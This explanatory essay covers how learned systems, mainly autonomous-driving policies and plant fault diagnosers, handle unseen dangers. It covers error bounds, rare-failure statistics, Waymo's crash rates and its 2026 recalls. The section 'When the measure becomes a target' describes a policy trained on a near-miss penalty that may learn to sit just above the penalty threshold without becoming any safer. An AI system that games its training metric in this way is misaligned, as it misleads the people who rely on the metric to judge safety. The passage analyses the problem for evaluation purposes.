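The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that engineers use to test fault diagnosis. According to *Addressing Domain Shift via Knowledge Space Sharing* (2023), it has 41 measured variables, 11 variables that operators can adjust, and 21 faults. Many studies leave some faults out of training but give the diagnostic system a description of each missing fault.

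Suppose a network has been trained on a sticking reactor valve and on a change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, but never on a sticking condenser valve. Engineers describe all three faults by a set of attributes, each marked one or zero. The network predicts these attributes from the sensor readings, then selects the fault whose description is closest to its predictions. The attributes and predictions here are illustrative.

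| Fault | Reactor | Condenser | Temperature change | Sticking valve | Squared distance from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | – |
| Reactor valve sticks (seen) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Condenser water changes temperature (seen) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Condenser valve sticks (unseen) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |

The network can identify a fault that was absent from its training data because it has learned the attributes "condenser" and "sticking valve" separately. *Learning to better see the unseen* (2024) tested this approach on 15 faults, leaving three out of training, and repeated the test with five random splits. Accuracy on the unseen faults rose for every method as engineers supplied more attributes.

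That is real transfer, but to a new combination of known elements rather than a new cause. Somebody had to know about the missing fault to describe it in the table. A leak nobody had thought of would have no row there, and the network would label it as the closest listed fault. Random splits can also make the test easier, because a missing fault often closely resembles one of the twelve that remain.

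Language models can have the same limitation. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) asks a language model to diagnose the same plant, but the prompt requires it to choose between normal operation and five defined faults. The model may never have been trained on data from the plant, but it still can't report a fault that is missing from the list. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) belongs to a line of work with the more modest aim of naming known faults and marking everything else as unknown. For safety, marking a fault as unknown is often more useful than confidently giving it the wrong name.

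### Editing one word at a time

Text researchers have tried a method similar to altering a near miss. They change a sentence just enough to reverse its label, then train a model on both versions. For example, "The plot was dull and I kept checking my watch" becomes "The plot was gripping and I kept checking my watch". The pair should teach the model that "dull" and "gripping" matter.

But all the text outside the edit now appears once with a positive label and once with a negative one. Within these pairs, a phrase like "checking my watch" doesn't help predict the label, although it is a good sign of boredom in real reviews. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), Joshi and He argue that minimal edits can keep a model from learning useful features that nobody edited, and they recommend more varied edits.

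Results from other studies are consistent with this. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) used the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training on edited examples improved performance on unfamiliar data, but no more than training on a similar number of ordinary examples, and it could make models less robust to deliberately difficult examples. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) produced looser rewrites automatically, and in most tests on unfamiliar data, training on these worked better than training on minimal edits by people. The human edits were better only when the test sentences were also edited by people.

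All three studies predate today's large language models, which learn from far more varied text before training on edited pairs, so the effect may now be smaller. But the pairs still have the same problem. If engineers make a thousand safe and dangerous copies of a scene that differ only in the gap to the car ahead, the brake lights are the same in both versions, so the policy can't learn from these copies that brake lights matter.

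### A bound on error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, offer a way to think about all these results. For a rule h that sorts situations into two classes, they show that

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ.

In words, the error on new data is at most the error on old data, plus a distance between the two kinds of data, plus the error of the best rule for both together. The last two terms are

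½ d(old, new) = max over h, h′ of |P_old(h ≠ h′) − P_new(h ≠ h′)|

λ = min over h of [error_old(h) + error_new(h)].

The distance is large if two of the rules the system could have learned agree on nearly all the old data but often disagree on the new data. λ is large if none of these rules works well on both the old and the new data.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the best joint rule. On new data, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h\* or where h\* is itself wrong. h and h\* disagree on new data at most ½ d more often than on old data, by the definition of the distance. On old data, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

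More data of the same kind does not reduce the distance or λ. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound with a separate term for learning from a limited sample. This term is proportional to √(V/n), where V measures the complexity of the available rules and n is the number of old examples. Four times as many cut-ins would halve it but would not change the terms for changes in the inputs and in the right answers.

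### From cut-ins to a braking car and a flooded road

Suppose a policy trained on cut-ins decides at each moment whether to slow down, and its error on cut-ins is 2%. In every dataset, half the moments are dangerous and half show a clear, dry road. The policy is then used behind a lead car that brakes, and later on a flooded road. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate which term causes the problem.

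| New danger | Input to the policy | ½ d | λ | Bound on new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car brakes | Gap and closing speed | 5% | 3% | 10% |
| Lead car brakes | Camera images | At least 49% | 3% | At least 54% |
| Flooded road | Gap and closing speed | At least 50% | At least 50% | Over 100% |
| Flooded road | Camera images | At least 50% | 3% | At least 55% |

A policy with an error of 50% could miss every danger while getting every clear road right, so only the 10% bound is reassuring. That bound applies when the policy receives only the gap and the closing speed. With only these inputs, a car cutting in looks nearly the same as a car braking, and one rule handles both.

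With camera images, the policy could have learned to slow when the gap closes quickly, or to slow when a vehicle crosses the lane line. Suppose these two rules disagree in 1% of the moments in the cut-in data. Behind a braking car, they disagree at every dangerous moment. Those moments make up half the braking data, so ½ d is at least 49%. A policy that learned the gap rule would do nearly as well as before, but one that learned the lane-line rule would hit the car, and the bound has to hold for both policies. Adding a few near misses behind braking cars would show during training that the lane-line rule fails.

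Removing details from the input can help with related dangers but make unrelated ones, such as a flooded road, impossible to recognise. The gap and closing speed are the same whether the empty road ahead is dry or under water, so every rule based on them gets half the moments wrong and λ is at least 50%. Camera images make a good joint rule possible, but the cut-in data gives no reason to prefer a rule that slows for water over one that ignores it.

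A bad bound shows that success on cut-ins doesn't guarantee success on other failure types, but a policy may still handle them well. Large vision models did much better on LAION-C's strange distortions than the worst case would suggest, probably because their varied training had already eliminated many brittle rules.

### Naming a danger and avoiding it

Control differs from classification because a controller may only need to slow down, without naming the fault. A car that mistakes a fallen mattress for an animal has misclassified it but can still brake correctly. The image and fault-diagnosis results may therefore overstate the difficulty of handling unseen dangers that call for the same response as familiar ones. This fits the driving models' performance, which fell only modestly when an unfamiliar animal crossed the road.

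These findings may be too optimistic for dangers that need a different response, such as the fast car approaching from behind. If a policy detects the flood late and brakes hard in the water, the car could lose its grip on the road, even though the policy correctly detected that something was wrong.

The bound also treats the new data as fixed, but in closed loop each action affects the situations that follow. For example, slowing 100 metres before the water leads to easier decisions than slowing at its edge. The bound also counts every error equally, so a harmless hesitation on an open road counts as much as a missed chance to stop.

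An anomaly detector could make the car slow whenever the scene looks unusual, without identifying what is unusual, but false alarms make this difficult. A detector that makes ten decisions a second and wrongly flags one ordinary moment in 1,000 would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. Easing off the accelerator that often might be tolerable, but emergency braking would endanger the cars behind.

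## Estimating the risk that remains

A policy that passes every simulated test will still fail sometimes on the road, and developers need to know how often. The most direct method is to count failures, but a good system fails too rarely for the count to give a reliable estimate.

### What a clean record rules out

If a system fails with probability p in each kilometre, it gets through n kilometres without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). That probability drops below 5% once pn exceeds 3. A clean record over n kilometres therefore excludes, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about

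3/n.

World Engine's policy drove 200 km in Shanghai without a disengagement. By the rule of three, this excludes disengagement rates above about 1.5 per 100 km. The base policy needed one intervention over the same distance. If both policies needed one every 200 km on average, each would have a 37% chance of finishing without any. To have an 80% chance of detecting a policy that halves this rate, the researchers would have to drive roughly 9,000 km with each policy.

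Each failure raises the bound. The last column shows how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate a death rate below the US figure of 1.26 per 100 million miles.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 238 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 376 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 500 million |

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) puts the average German driver's accident rate at about one per 100,000 hours. Showing that an automated car matches this rate would take 300,000 hours without an accident, or 34 years of non-stop driving by one car. A hundred cars could do it in about four months, but the rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Strictly, every software update restarts the count, and a clean record on dry roads provides no bound on the failure rate in snow. Popov and colleagues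 conclude that developers need some other basis for confidence before they deploy a large fleet.

### Making danger frequent and weighting it back

Accelerated testing gets more failures out of each simulated kilometre. The simulator makes dangerous behaviour more common than it is on real roads, then reduces the weight of each resulting crash to compensate. The method is called importance sampling, and its estimate over n runs is

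crash rate = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ) · crashᵢ,

where pᵢ is the natural probability of what the traffic did in run i, qᵢ is its probability in the test, and crashᵢ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in dangerously in one encounter in 10,000, and the test raises this to one in 10. Each crash after such a cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If 1,000 test encounters produce 100 dangerous cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or two crashes per 100,000 encounters. Ordinary simulation would need a million encounters to produce 20 crashes.

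The natural probabilities have to be right. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the simulator assumes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate.

The estimate also leaves out anything the generator cannot produce. Suppose the same car would crash in flooded lanes in another three of every 100,000 encounters, but the simulator has no water. The true rate is then five per 100,000, but the test still gives an estimate of two. Running the test longer only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. If the generator produces a danger less often than it occurs in real traffic, a similar error can result, because a short test will probably contain no example of that danger and the results will not show that it is missing.

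*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* used importance sampling in its Mcity assessment of Autoware and estimated one crash every 330 miles, compared with one every 330,000 for an average human driver. At Autoware's rate, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so the speedup from importance sampling was convenient but not essential. The speedup would matter much more for a system as safe as an average human driver, because ordinary simulation would need about 33 million miles to reach the same precision.

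The test also found faults that nobody had designed a scenario for. Autoware could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, and its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. The traffic covered only urban roads in normal weather, so the crash rate applies only to those conditions.

The same assessment includes a set of 14 fixed scenarios, which represent 71.5% of crash types on urban roads. For cut-ins, the researchers graded each test case by comparing the braking needed to avoid a collision with how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They ran each case three times, and the system passed if it never collided. Three runs without a collision are very weak evidence by themselves, because a system that crashes in 63% of attempts would still pass 5% of the time. Results from similar cases add some evidence, but this part of the assessment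 is more a check of competence than a measurement of risk.

Popov and colleagues model a car that moves at random between eight states, rather than simulating traffic in detail. The states are defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 m/s, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. In a hazardous state, the car may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or miss it. On fast stretches between intersections, a missed hazard lasts 0.8 seconds on average before the car detects it or crashes.

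This is quick to calculate and shows which component contributes most to the risk. But in the model, accidents can happen only in the braking states, which the researchers identify from human drivers who slowed at 2 m/s² or more. If people slow gently for standing water, the model would class the water as harmless.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory uses near misses to estimate how often crashes occur. If events become rarer in a regular way as they get closer to a collision, a curve fitted to the near misses can be extended to collisions.

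For post-encroachment time, a crash corresponds to zero seconds. Engineers choose a threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds, collect all the events below it, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to how far below it they fall. The probability that one of these events is a crash is then

P(crash) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ controls how quickly events thin out towards zero. The shape ξ controls whether the thinning speeds up or slows down. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ). If the bracket is zero or negative, the probability is zero.

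Suppose an intersection has 1,000 events a year below 1.5 seconds, and the scale is 0.3 seconds, so u/σ = 5.

| Shape ξ | Events under 1 s | Events under 0.5 s | Calculation for a crash | Crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 214 | 56 | 1.5^(−10) | 17 |
| 0 | 189 | 36 | e^(−5) | 6.7 |
| −0.1 | 162 | 17 | 0.5^10 | About 1 |
| −0.2 | 132 | 4 | 0^5 | None |

The four curves differ moderately at one second, where there is plenty of data, and far more at zero seconds, where there is hardly any. With a shape parameter of −0.2, the estimated probability of a crash is zero, but only because the fitted curve happens to end at exactly zero seconds.

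A year of data narrows this down. If engineers fit all 1,000 events and get a shape of −0.1 and a scale of 0.3, the usual large-sample formulas give a 95% range of about 0.3 to 3.3 crashes a year. An estimate based only on one actual crash in that year would have a range of 0.03 to 5.6, so the near misses are worth using. With only 100 events to fit, the range widens to between 0.02 and 47, which is too wide to be useful.

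Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, compared such estimates with crash records for right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. At seven of them, the estimate fell within the confidence interval around the historical crash count. This is encouraging for a method that uses no crash data, although the estimates for the other five fell outside the interval. They thought eight hours of observation at each site was probably too short, and a simulation suggested that estimates from three to six weeks of observation would be as precise as those from four years of crash counts.

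Longer observation cannot help if crashes and near misses have different causes. Extending the curve assumes that a crash is a near miss with slightly worse timing. This is plausible when two drivers misjudge a gap at a junction, but much less so when the driver never tried to avoid the collision, as in many of the serious truck crashes Knipling studied, or when the car never detected the pedestrian.

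### When the measure becomes a target

Training on near misses creates another problem for estimates based on them. Lu and colleagues at Waymo developed a system in which the policy loses reward whenever it comes within a metre of another vehicle. A policy trained this way should come that close less often, whether or not it has become better at avoiding crashes.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 near misses and 10 crashes a year. Five crashes come from misjudged gaps and five from objects the cars failed to detect. After training, the policy leaves larger gaps, which removes 90% of the near misses and 90% of the gap crashes but doesn't reduce the risk from undetected objects. Applying the old ratio of 100 near misses per crash gives an estimate of one crash next year, but the expected number is 5.5.

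Extreme value theory has the same weakness. If the policy learns to keep every gap just above the penalty threshold, the fitted curve mostly describes the penalty.

Developers can partly address this problem by testing on a second measure that they did not use in training. If they train on time to collision, they could test on the deceleration needed to avoid a collision, but the two are closely related, so a policy that improves one will usually improve the other for the same reason. Measurements from a roadside camera are more independent because they include objects the car missed. Simulated collisions are better still, provided the simulator also reproduces the car's perception errors. With any of these measures, developers still have to recheck the ratio of near misses to crashes after training, which requires the crash data they were trying to do without.

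### Estimating failure types nobody has seen

All these methods concern dangers that somebody has measured or simulated. Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking, gives a rough idea of how much is missing. If N failures include N₁ types that occurred exactly once, the probability that the next failure will be of a new type is about

N₁/N.

For example, if 200 failures include 30 types seen only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15%. This is because, if we treat each of the 200 failures in turn as the latest one, 30 of them are of a type that does not appear among the other 199.

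The estimate is a share of failures, so developers need the overall failure rate to turn it into a risk. If the 200 failures happened over 10 million km, new types should appear about three times per million km. The 15% is also uncertain, with a 95% range of about 8% to 22% if another 15 types occurred exactly twice.

Good–Turing estimation assumes that failures occur independently, that the mix of types stays the same, and that somebody notices and classifies every failure. The estimate also depends on how finely developers divide failures into types. If they merge "child behind a van" with "adult behind a bus", two types seen once each become one type seen twice, and the estimate falls although the car is no safer. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so a new type of failure that scrapes a kerb counts as much as one that hits a child.

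Retraining breaks the assumption that the mix of failure types is stable. If developers use the 200 failures to reduce failures of every known type by 90%, while unknown types stay as common as before, unknown types will make up a larger share of the failures that remain.

| | Failures of known types per million km | Failures of unknown types per million km | Chance that the next failure is new |
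|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 17 | 3 | 15% |
| After retraining | 1.7 | 3 | 64% |

The car is much safer, with 4.7 failures per million kilometres instead of 20, but a developer who still quotes 15% is badly wrong about what the next failure will look like. Retraining can also introduce new types of failure, as in Liu's seesaw problem. A valid estimate must use only failures of the new version, which will take longer to collect because they are rarer.

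### Crash rates from a working fleet

Counts from large fleets can eventually replace some of these estimates. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers.

The comparison was difficult because US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automation, including many that no ordinary driver would report to the police. The researchers read the description of each crash involving a highly automated vehicle and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They found that only 22% would have been reported, even including the doubtful cases.

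Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rate at 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. A count of 64 has a 95% range of about 49 to 82, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between 60% and 76%.

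| Comparison | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Injury crashes | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes.

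The method may slightly understate Waymo's advantage, because it counts Waymo crashes that should have been reported but only the human crashes that were. But the results depend on the researchers' judgement of brief crash descriptions, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading these one by one cannot continue as the fleets grow. The human benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a crash rate below the average does not show that the cars drive more safely than a careful person.

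This is much stronger evidence of safety than any simulated test covered so far, but only for the driving it includes. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo did not operate during the study period. It also covers too few miles to establish the risk of death. At the average US rate, we would expect 0.6 deaths in 50 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 6 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the average for human drivers.

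The crash rates describe the whole service, including its sensors, maps, remote staff and choice of roads. They can't show how much any training method, including near-miss training, contributed.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

An average crash rate can hide rare failures, as Waymo's recalls in 2026 show. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and told the US regulator, NHTSA, that entering such water can lead to loss of control (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

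The sensors had worked and the car had responded in the right direction, but it failed because it did not stop. A search based on time to collision or post-encroachment time would miss this event if no other road user was nearby.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Restricting where a car drives can reduce risk immediately, but it does not make the policy better at handling unexpected water.

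The second recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

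According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause resembles the seesaw problem, because avoiding one danger led the car into another, but the filing does not explain how the software came to have those priorities.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every affected driverless vehicle by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Neither filing mentions near-miss training, either as a cause of the failures or as part of the remedy.

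The problem came back, with eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California then barred Waymo from its freeways until the company could show that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Waymo stopped using freeways across the US and recalled 4,488 vehicles.

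None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not count toward a crash rate like the one in the IIHS study. They also happened on roads that the study excluded. A fleet can therefore have far fewer crashes than human drivers while repeatedly making a mistake that a regulator considers an imminent hazard.

Most of the calculations above also assume that incidents are independent, and these were not. The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days, because cars running the same software met the same closures and made the same mistake. Treating them as 13 independent events would give a 95% range of 7 to 22 for the number to expect in a similar period. Treating them as three independent occasions gives a range of 0.6 to 9, which is more than twice as wide relative to the count. Good–Turing estimation would also be inaccurate, because a type that seven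 cars encounter on one night no longer counts as a type seen once.

Another recall in November involved a new combination of familiar elements. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The same report describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo released a software update for that problem in late 2025, but most of the violations happened after it said the remedy was in place.
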